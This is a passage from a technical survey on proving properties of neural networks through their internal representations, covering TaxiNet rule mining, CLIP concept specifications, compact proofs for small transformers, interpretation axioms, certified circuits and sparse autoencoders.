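The argument so far assumes that h classifies every image correctly, but Cheng and colleagues also consider its errors. False alarms don't compromise safety, since they only add cases for the verifier to check. Missed bends matter because the proof doesn't cover images for which h outputs 0. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require the network to behave safely on any training images where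 h misses the bend.

This number can look better than it should. Suppose 5% of images show a right bend and h misses a tenth of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds for 99.5% of all images, but the proof doesn't cover a tenth of the right-bend images. The share of right-bend images that h misses would be more informative.

The missed bends are also unlikely to be a random tenth, because the characterizer h takes its input from the same late neurons that determine the steering. If low sun keeps the early layers from detecting a bend, the late neurons will have activations like those for a straight road, so h will probably output "no bend" and the network will probably steer straight. The proof then excludes the images on which the network is most likely to fail. It shows that the network steers acceptably when its late layers register a bend, but not that they register every bend.

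The team could not train a usable characterizer for some scene properties. For example, the one for traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They explain this with the theory that a network discards information it doesn't need for its output, but the small classifier may also have been too weak to find the information. If the information is missing from the late layers, the network's suggestions can't depend on neighbouring traffic, which a safety engineer would want to know even without a proof.

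### Runway features in TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), it estimates the aircraft's position from an image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

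Engineers can verify such a system without naming internal features. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives conditions on TaxiNet's outputs alone under which the whole system is safe. But engineers would still need to know when the network violates those conditions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a neuron rule that covers 755 of 5,554 test images, and TaxiNet's output was wrong on all 755. Engineers can use the rule to trigger a warning, but they can't tell from it whether these images have shadows, tyre marks or something else in common.

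Gopinath and colleagues address this with *feature-guided analysis*, an application of their tool Prophecy. The decision tree predicts whether the image has a certain feature instead of predicting the network's output. One rule might be that the image contains a shadow if one neuron's value is at most 0.68 and another's is at most 0.34.

For TaxiNet, the features came from discussions with domain experts. The team labelled 450 runway images by hand and used half to mine rules from the last three hidden layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. The labelling itself exposed gaps in the data: every image showed a cloudy day with good visibility. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, reprint the results for the best rule per feature, measured on the other half of the images:

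| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Shadow absent | 3 | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Light skid marks | 4 | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft right of line | 3 | 92.3% | 95.1% |
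| Aircraft left of line | 3 | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft on line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Heading away from line | 3 | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Heading towards line | 7 | 73.9% | 16.5% |

The rules are short, and several are accurate. The shadow rules are better evidence that the method can find features than the rules for "left" and "right", since nobody trained TaxiNet to report shadows. TaxiNet's task is to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line, so the layers just before the output must contain information about left and right. The rule for "no skid marks" comes from only five training images, and the rule for "aircraft on line" is wrong in more than six cases out of seven, although both were perfect on the images they were mined from.

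To use a feature in a requirement, an engineer replaces its name with its rule. "If the image contains a shadow, the position error stays below a metre" becomes "if these three neurons are in these ranges, the error stays below a metre". The rule misses about 31% of the images with a shadow, so a proof of the new requirement wouldn't cover them. As with the characterizer, recall determines how much of the original requirement a proof covers. A verifier would also need a different postcondition here, because the true position isn't part of the network. The original study planned proofs with the verifier Marabou but didn't carry any out.

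The team also suggests using the centre-line rules as a guard that rejects images outside the operational design domain, but a rough calculation suggests that the guard could miss many of them. On 2,000 test images, the rule for "centre line present" applied to 1,822. At the 93% precision in the table, about 128 of these have no line. The rule had perfect recall, so the remaining 178 images presumably have no line either. The guard would then let through about 128 of 306 images without a line, or four in ten. The estimate rests on a small labelled sample, but it shows that a rule with 93% precision can still be a poor guard when most images have the feature.

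#### An object detector and a replication

The second network was YOLOv4-Tiny, which finds vehicles and pedestrians in street scenes. Here the labels came with the dataset, so 2,000 images were available for mining and another 2,000 for testing. The rules covered the presence and absence of four features, such as "pedestrian present" and "vehicle parked". On average they had 18 conditions, a precision of 74% and a recall of 32%.

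The layer had 798,720 neurons, so some rules may fit by coincidence, as with those mined from CLIP. But these rules do better than random ones. If a feature occurs in a share p of images, a rule that fires at random is right with probability p when it predicts the feature and 1 − p when it predicts its absence, so the two precisions add up to 100%. For "pedestrian" they add up to 147%, and for the other three features to between 141% and 160%. The "pedestrian" rule still misses two thirds of the pedestrians, so it would be of little use to a verifier as a precondition.

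Formica and colleagues could not repeat either experiment because TaxiNet is proprietary and neither the retrained detector nor the code was available. They wrote their own implementation of the method and tested it on handwritten digits and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision rose above 99%, with a recall of 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma.

We can learn little about runway markings from these results, because most of the features were the classes the networks had been trained to recognise. The rest were combinations of classes, such as "circle" for the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9. For lymphoma, the labels of the small image patches seem to come from the network's own confident classifications, so the rules were predicting the network's classifications rather than a pathologist's. The study is more useful as evidence about retraining. When Formica and colleagues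 trained the same lymphoma network on five different splits of the data, the average recall of newly mined rules ranged from 67% to 90%. Rules mined after retraining may therefore cover much less than the old ones did.

Joining rules can improve recall. The rules from one tree never overlap, so the recall of "rule 1 or rule 2" is the sum of the two recalls. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) joined the ten rules with the highest training recall for each feature. Recall on test images rose by 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. A verifier has to check up to ten boxes for a joined rule instead of one, which is a modest amount of extra work. Nobody has yet reported results for TaxiNet.

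### Concepts from captions

Labelling images for every feature takes a lot of work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, obtain predicates from CLIP instead. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of 512 numbers. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

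cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|).

The team finds a direction for "metallic" without labeling any images. They insert the word into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and average the resulting text vectors. They do the same for "ears". An image satisfies the *strength predicate* "metallic > ears" if its vector is more similar to the metallic direction than to the ears direction.

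The network under study was ResNet18, a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its vector just before the last layer has 512 values, as CLIP's does, but the values don't mean the same thing. Mangal and colleagues therefore learn a map from ResNet18's space to CLIP's, r(w) = Mw + d, where w is ResNet18's vector. They choose the matrix M and the vector d to minimise the average squared distance between r(w) and CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images, the map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

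Strength predicates are convenient for a verifier because they reduce to linear inequalities. The length of the image vector appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Suppose the vectors have two components, with (1, 0) as the metallic direction and (0.6, 0.8) as the ears direction. For an image vector z, "metallic > ears" then means z₁ > 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, or z₁ > 2z₂.

Suppose the classifier labels an image "truck" whenever z₁ > z₂, and the property requires "metallic > ears" for every image labeled "truck". The point (3, 2) is a counterexample because the classifier labels it "truck", but its metallic value is 3 and its ears value is 4. The property holds everywhere in the smaller region where z₁ is at least 4 and z₂ is at most 1.9.

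### A language for concept properties

Mangal and colleagues call their specification language Con_spec. Its two basic statements are that one concept is stronger than another in an image and that the classifier predicts a certain class. Writers combine these with "not", "and" and "or". One specification is

predict(truck) implies wheels > ears,

which demands that the classifier call something a truck for a plausible reason. Another uses the predicate hasCon and says that an image with metal and wheels but no ears must be a truck or a car.

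hasCon is defined so that an image has a concept if that concept is stronger than all the others on the list. Taken literally, this definition means that no image can have both metal and wheels, because each would have to be stronger than the other, so the second specification would be true of any classifier. Mangal and colleagues avoid this in practice by comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image, which someone has to identify beforehand.

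Mangal and colleagues ran their test on RIVAL10, a collection of photographs that people have labelled with 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 strength predicates that a truck should satisfy. The ten classes together have 522. Mangal and colleagues inferred these candidate specifications from data, but they expect domain experts to write them in a real project. They tried to verify only the candidates that held for more than 95% of training images.

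#### What the solver could prove

The proof works on ResNet18's last layer. Mangal and colleagues show that checking a specification on the whole network for a set of images is equivalent to checking it on the last layer for the corresponding set of internal vectors. Because the layer is linear, a solver needs at most a few seconds per specification. The layer has only 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, and the rest of the network affects the proof only through the choice of region.

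Most of the difficulty is in that choice. The team first took the smallest box around the vectors of all images that ResNet18 classifies as trucks, then a box around only the correctly classified ones. For these boxes, they mostly report how badly each specification can fail, rather than whether it holds. "Rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding for trucks, while "wheels > colored-eyes" failed by a wide margin.

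Mangal and colleagues then used neuron patterns from Prophecy to divide the truck images into 11 groups and the car images into 10, with one box per group. Failures were generally smaller in these boxes, and each box satisfied a different set of specifications. Two truck boxes and one car box satisfied every specification, but each contained only one vector, so the proof showed no more than running the network once would have. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare them to local robustness.

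They also applied the method to CLIP itself, used as a classifier, and found counterexamples to every specification they tried. They centred each box on the average vector of a class and extended it 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in every dimension. They intended these boxes to contain many realistic vectors, but it is doubtful that they do. If a vector's 512 values were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would fall inside even the largest box. Real values are correlated, which makes the share higher, but a counterexample in such a box is still weak evidence about photographs.

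### Whether a predicate means what its name says

Mangal and colleagues say the main limitation of their proofs is that they are sound only relative to how the predicates are interpreted. If the test for "wheels" responds to something else, a proof that uses it may be mathematically valid but is not about wheels. The same limitation applies to the characterizer and the runway rules. A formula can fail to match its name in several ways, and each requires a different test.

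#### Information the network doesn't use

A *probe* is a model trained to read a property from a network's internal values. Cheng's characterizer is one example. Probes can find information that has no effect on the output. Suppose a third neuron in the steering miniature tracks shadows perfectly, but the formula for the angle doesn't use it. A rule for "shadow" based on that neuron would have perfect precision and recall, but shadows would not affect the steering through that neuron. As Gopinath and colleagues point out, showing that a concept causes an output takes a separate step, such as an *intervention*, in which a researcher changes the internal value and observes the effect on the output.

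If an engineer wants to prove that the network behaves well whenever there is a shadow, the rule only has to pick out images with shadows, and the network doesn't have to use that information. Whether the network uses it matters a great deal, though, if the engineer wants to know whether shadows cause TaxiNet's errors. The feature-guided study found that TaxiNet was inaccurate on images with dark skid marks and suggested retraining it on more such images. But *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that adding a tyre mark to simulated runways had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. The two studies may have used different versions of the network and different marks, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, dark skid marks could be common on a part of the runway that is difficult for some other reason. Adding marks to the real images would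 settle this more directly than collecting more images.

Hu and colleagues used an intervention to test the map between ResNet18 and CLIP. Their debugging method passes ResNet18's internal vector through the map and lets CLIP classify the result. If CLIP gives a different answer than it does for the original image, the method blames the layers that extract features. Otherwise it blames the final layer. To see whether this works, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising a few weights:

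| Where the damage was | Errors blamed on feature layers | Errors blamed on final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All convolutional layers | 4,271 | 405 |
| Final layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third residual block only | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method located the damage correctly in more than 90% of cases when the damage affected all the convolutional layers or the final layer. When the damage was in the third residual block, which is one of the feature layers, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the final layer. The map detects large faults in ResNet18's features but can miss smaller ones. A predicate evaluated through the map could therefore look normal even though the features behind it are damaged.

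#### Directions that mix concepts

A photograph of a truck shows the wheels together with a road, a metal body and the truck itself, so a direction named "wheels" could respond to any of these. Mangal and colleagues validated their directions by checking how often test images of a class satisfy the predicates for that class. For trucks, the rates were high except for predicates about text. But a direction that represented "vehicle" would pass this test just as well as one that represented "wheels".

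RIVAL10 would allow a stricter test because it has labels for individual images and masks that mark where each attribute appears. One could compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels, or paint over the wheels, and check whether "wheels > ears" becomes weaker. If it doesn't, the direction needs a different name.

A comparison between two concepts also always ranks one above the other, even if the image contains neither. Hu and colleagues found that correctly classified trucks mostly satisfy "tail > beak", although trucks have no tails or beaks. They suggest that other concepts in the image may influence the result. Such a predicate can be useful in a statistical monitor, but a specification that includes it has no clear meaning for a person.

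*If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) cites evidence that vision-language models often represent a concept by something other than visual attributes such as colour and shape, and finds that different models emphasise different attributes for similar concepts. A specification could therefore hold with one model's representation of "metallic" and fail with another's. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, 2026) says it is still unclear whether such models represent an image the way a person would describe it, and trains new concept representations to bring the two closer.

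Directions can come from images instead of captions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) extracts them with probes trained on labelled examples and from the centres of groups of examples, and treats "red square" as a concept alongside "red" and "square". If an image-based direction for "wheels" differed greatly from the caption-based one, at least one of them would be misleading. Running a specification with both would be an easy way to check for this.

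#### Misread scenes

A predicate can also have the right meaning in general and be wrong about a particular image. Mangal and colleagues show an image of a plane that ResNet18 classifies as a ship. CLIP recognises the plane when given the image directly, but classifies the vector mapped from ResNet18 as a ship. The map isn't necessarily at fault, because ResNet18 may have encoded something like a ship. A predicate evaluated on that vector describes what the network has encoded, which can differ from what the image shows.

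CLIP can be wrong too. The version that Hu and colleagues used was 14.8% accurate under changes in brightness. They limit their method to inputs that CLIP classifies correctly and to changes that it can tolerate. This excludes conditions in which engineers most need a reliable specification, such as when a car enters a tunnel or drives toward a low sun.

The effect of a misreading depends on whether the predicate is the property's precondition or its postcondition. In "if the road bends right, don't steer far left", the predicate is the precondition, and the dangerous error is missing a bend. In "if the classifier outputs truck, then wheels > ears", it is the postcondition, and the dangerous error is for the predicate to be true of an image without wheels, because the proof would then certify a plausible reason that doesn't exist. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors, so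 engineers should report the share of missed cases for a precondition and the share of false positives for a postcondition, both measured on held-out images.

Engineers can also use such error rates to judge how much the proof adds to testing. Suppose the bend characterizer recognises the bend in all 300 independent images of right bends. As with the 300 bearing windows, this limits its failure rate in similar conditions to about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if engineers also ran the driving network on those images and it never steered far left, they would have the same bound on wrong steering without any proof.

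The proof is more useful when conditions change. Even if an image looks unlike any in the sample, the network will not steer far left as long as the late neuron values stay within the recorded ranges and the characterizer still reports a bend. This also holds for an image designed by an attacker. The attacker would have to make the network miss the bend, and the proof does not protect against that.

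## From a reverse-engineered algorithm to a proof in small transformers

A concept predicate names one internal value or direction. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover, from a network's weights and activations, the whole algorithm it has learned. If they succeed, they can use the algorithm to prove properties of the network's outputs without trying every input. They have done this for very small networks that solve exact problems, such as finding the largest of several numbers.

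Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. For each position it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. This list starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to the numbers in it. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It scores the tokens read so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current position's residual stream. Most transformers also have ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers. At the last position, the transformer scores every possible next token and predicts the one with the highest score.

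### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head and no layers of neurons. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs, although each had seen fewer than 2.5% of them in training.

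To recover the algorithm, Gross and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices along three paths. The first determines where attention goes, the second what the head copies from there, and the third carries the last token directly to the output. They found that a token's attention score depends almost entirely on its size and rises by about 1.236 per unit. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. The second path then copies the attended number to the output. The third path and the order of the numbers have very little effect.

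For the input 12, 40, 3, 39, the head gives 77% of its attention to 40, 23% to 39 and almost none to the other two, so 40 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

### Counting cases instead of sequences

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional position multiplies the work by at least 64. Gross and colleagues look for shorter proofs. Each combines a program that computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is essentially the program's running time.

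A much shorter program is possible because attention takes a weighted average. Fix the last token and a wrong answer w. Let a(t) be the attention score of token t, and let v(t) be how far copying t raises w's score relative to the right answer's. D is the direct path's contribution to the same difference. Without the small effects of position, w ties with or beats the right answer only if

D + Σ e^a(tᵢ)·v(tᵢ) / Σ e^a(tᵢ) ≥ 0.

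Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ e^a(tᵢ)·(v(tᵢ) + D) ≥ 0.

Each token now contributes its own term to the sum. In the input 3, 9, 6, 4, replacing both 3 and 6 with whichever has the larger term can't make the sum smaller. So if the model is right on 3, 9, 3, 4 and on 6, 9, 6, 4, it must also be right on 3, 9, 6, 4. Gross and colleagues use the term *pure sequences* for inputs like 3, 9, 3, 4, which contain at most one value besides the largest token and the last one. The full proof also accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order.

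The saving is easy to count with a vocabulary of ten digits, where four positions allow 10,000 sequences. Let m be the largest digit in a sequence.

- If the last digit is m, the other three positions contain between zero and three copies of a smaller digit, and m elsewhere. This gives 1 + 3m cases.
- If the last digit is one of the m smaller digits, then m must occupy at least one of the other positions, which leaves room for at most two copies of a third digit. This gives 1 + 2m cases for each last digit, or m + 2m² in total.

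Together these make 1 + 4m + 2m² cases for each m, and adding them up for m from 0 to 9 gives 760. With 64 possible numbers, the same formula gives 178,816 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences. For inputs that are 20 numbers long, there would be about 1.6 million cases instead of 10³⁶ sequences.

The program then converts cases back into sequences. Suppose the largest digit is 9, the last is 4, and two of the other three positions contain digits below 9. If the check succeeds for the digits 0 to 7 but fails for 8, the program counts 3 · 8² = 192 sequences as proved, since the 9 can be in any of three positions and each of the other two can hold any of eight digits. There are 243 such sequences, and the program treats the other 51 as wrong even if the model gets them right.

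### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. A selection shows the range:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Pure sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of tokens, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of tokens, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first operation count looks too high. One run of a network this small should take roughly 2¹⁶ operations, so running it on all sequences should take about 2⁴⁰. Even so, the proof with pure sequences would take about 30,000 times fewer operations.

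The proofs in the last two rows cover tokens two at a time and use the worst case for the rest, which can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose a margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is 10 if y = 1 and 0 if y = 0, while g is close to −10 if y = 1 and close to 0 if y = 0. The margin is always close to 0, but adding the separate minimums of f and g gives about −10. Moving g's average for each y into f before taking the minimums avoids most of this underestimate, and it doubled the proved accuracy.

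Across all the strategies, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be stronger for models that fitted the recovered description of attention more closely. The team also tested 604 models with longer inputs, some with a larger vocabulary. For inputs of 20 numbers, the pure-sequence proof established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, whereas trying every sequence would have taken an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

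The property proved here comes from the requirement that the output be the largest number. The recovered algorithm is used only to prove it, like the activation pattern that shortened a proof for ACAS Xu. A mistake in the algorithm can weaken the bound but not make it false, so the strength of the bound also measures how good the interpretation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

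#### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the interpretation leaves out. Attention in these models almost perfectly follows a single pattern based on token size, and the next strongest pattern is about 600 times weaker. But Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind this pattern separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing.

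For example, the sum of 10,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs is typically about 1, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

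### Modular addition and permutations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a layer of neurons. Their transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such models turn numbers into angles, which makes addition wrap around as on a clock face, but hadn't explained how the neurons contribute to the calculation.

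Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons carry out numerical integration. For a candidate answer c and an angle step k, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron provides the height of one rectangle under the curve, and the next layer adds up the areas. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The model uses several angle steps at once.

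This explanation lets a program prove an upper limit on the sum's error in time proportional to the number of neurons, without trying all 59² pairs of inputs. For the model's four main angle steps, the proved limit was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as informative, but a naive limit they mention is already 85%, so the worst of the four is only a modest improvement. The proof covers the integral, not the final answer. There are only 3,481 pairs, and the model is right on all of them, so the proof is mainly useful for testing the explanation.

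Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made a similar test of competing explanations. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer and no attention, to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked, and wrote a program that turns their explanation into a proof:

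1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how much of that lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

If the right answer leads by 10 points and the loss is at most 6, the real network is right as well. If the loss could be 12, the program counts the pair as wrong.

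The new explanation gave an average bound of 50% in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half, although all of them were almost always right. When the team inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks deviated from the explanation. An explanation from one of the earlier studies gave 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic, so this result doesn't show that the older explanation is false. But the more common test, changing internal values and observing the effect, gave similar results even for a network that the older explanation could not fit.

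### Checking an interpretation step by step

Most interpretations come without a proof. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms for judging them. They treat the network and its interpretation as two programs with the same number of steps. After each step, a function α translates the network's activations into the interpretation's symbols, much as a probe does, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. For a random input, each of these statements must hold with probability at least 1 − ε:

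1. *Prefix equivalence.* If both programs run from the start through step i, the network's translated activations match the interpretation's symbols.
2. *Component equivalence.* If the interpretation's step i starts from the network's own translated activations, it gives the same symbols as the network's step i.
3. *Prefix replaceability.* If the interpretation replaces the network's first i steps and the network does the rest, the final output stays the same.
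4. *Component replaceability.* The same is true if the interpretation replaces only step i.

Checking each step separately isn't enough because their errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on a different 2% of inputs, each step looks accurate on its own, but the whole interpretation can fail on 20%.

#### A transformer that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁". The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes all ten clauses true. The transformer answered correctly on 99.76% of test formulas.

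The first layer collects each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer. Each responds to formulas that are true under some of the 32 possible assignments, and the transformer outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. It has in effect learned to try every assignment. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways, with simple lists of assignments and with decision trees that allow more complicated conditions.

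They then estimated ε on test formulas. The table gives upper limits at 95% confidence:

| What goes wrong | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses after the first layer don't match | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Output changes when the interpretation replaces the first layer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Active neurons don't match | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Output changes when the interpretation replaces everything up to these neurons | 1.3% | 0.3% |

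The first row means there were no mismatches in 80,000 formulas, and the limit comes from the same calculation as in the random tests of G. The 18.2% is high because a formula counts as a mismatch if any one of 34 neurons is wrong. If the neurons failed independently, each would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

The simple lists predict the output better than the trees but describe the neurons less accurately. This is a good argument for the first two axioms, because someone who looked only at outputs would choose the lists.

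The low figures in the last row also depend on a correction in γ, which sets every active neuron to 2 even though a neuron counts as active above 0.5. Without this boost, the output changed for 25% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the lists. The interpretation leaves out how strongly the neurons respond, which evidently matters.

None of this proves anything about the transformer. The values of ε have the grade "holding with a stated probability", for random formulas of the same kind. Palumbo and colleagues used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to evaluate whether the neuron descriptions can classify every formula correctly, but a proof about the descriptions applies to the transformer only for formulas where the two agree. The tests estimate how many such formulas there are but don't identify them.

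The result also depends on when two internal states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues examined a well-known interpretation of a transformer that adds modulo 113. They found a perfect match when they counted states as equal if they had the same effect on the output. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input.

### Circuits with guarantees

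Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour, without working out the full algorithm. To test it, they usually fix everything outside it at a constant such as zero (called patching) and check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to show that the two sets of scores stay within a tolerance δ of each other everywhere in a neighbourhood of given images. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds. They compared it with the same algorithm using samples:

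| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Components, proved | Time for the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The proved circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood by construction. They need only one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, most of which were therefore slightly too small. Finding a circuit with samples takes under a second.

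Removing components one at a time doesn't always produce the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with the logical operation XOR (⊕), for which x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0, so the circuit x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ computes x₂. Removing any single part changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. Minimal activation patterns don't have this problem, and Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits also avoid it if they agree with the network when the components outside the circuit take any values from a suitable range, not just zero.

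These are image networks, and the guarantee covers small neighbourhoods. It shows that the circuit behaves like the network there, but not what the circuit computes or whether its answer is right.

Recent guarantees for transformers are narrower still. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention near a single input, for example that the most attended tokens stay the same under small changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This helps guard against chance results, but a stable circuit can still be a wrong explanation. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified copies of a transformer's blocks, but only for a given distribution of prompts.

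### Sparse autoencoders

In a large language model, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so an algorithm written in terms of neurons would be unreadable. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations in more readable units. It expresses an activation vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e.

The vectors d₁, d₂, … are learned directions, and there are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. The numbers f₁, f₂, … are the strengths of the *features*, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The vector b is constant, and e is the *reconstruction error*, the difference between the activation and the sum of the other terms. Training makes e small while keeping few features active. With directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), strengths 1 and 2, and b = 0, the features add up to (2.2, 1.6). If the activation was (2.2, 1.7),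 the error is (0, 0.1).

People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so its name needs the same checks as a concept direction in CLIP. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by its *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared length of e to the variance of x. This measure can make the reconstruction seem more accurate than it is, since at 71% the error is still typically about √0.29 ≈ 54% as long as the activation's distance from its average.

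Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, the team compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained either the directions or the activations of the features to random values:

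| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions did almost as well on all three. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that trained features are meaningful, though this doesn't show that they are meaningless. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible, so a specification written in terms of one autoencoder's features might have no counterpart in another's.

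#### What the leftover part does to a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that whenever a feature for "open quotation mark" is strong, the model gives a closing mark a higher score than some other token. The rest of the model receives the full activation x, including the error e, so the proof has to cover every error that can occur.

Suppose the rest of the model is linear, the features give the closing mark a lead of 2, and the lead depends on the activation through a weight vector of length 1. If the activation has 4,096 components and the error has length 5 and a random direction, the error typically changes the lead by about 5/√4096 ≈ 0.08. But a proof that uses only the error's length must allow for a change of 5, which is larger than the lead, so the proof fails. Gross and colleagues met this obstacle in a one-layer model, and in a large model such errors can combine across many layers.

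An engineer could add a limit on e to the precondition and have a monitor check the limit while the model is in use, as Cheng and colleagues did with neuron ranges in the Audi network. In this example the limit would have to be below 2, so the property would not cover the typical input.

A list of features is also not an algorithm, because it only describes the activations at one point. A proof requires a description of how the next layer turns those activations into new ones. Yip and colleagues make this point about layers of neurons, and cite evidence that sparse features don't fully capture the structure of frontier models.

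### How far the proofs reach

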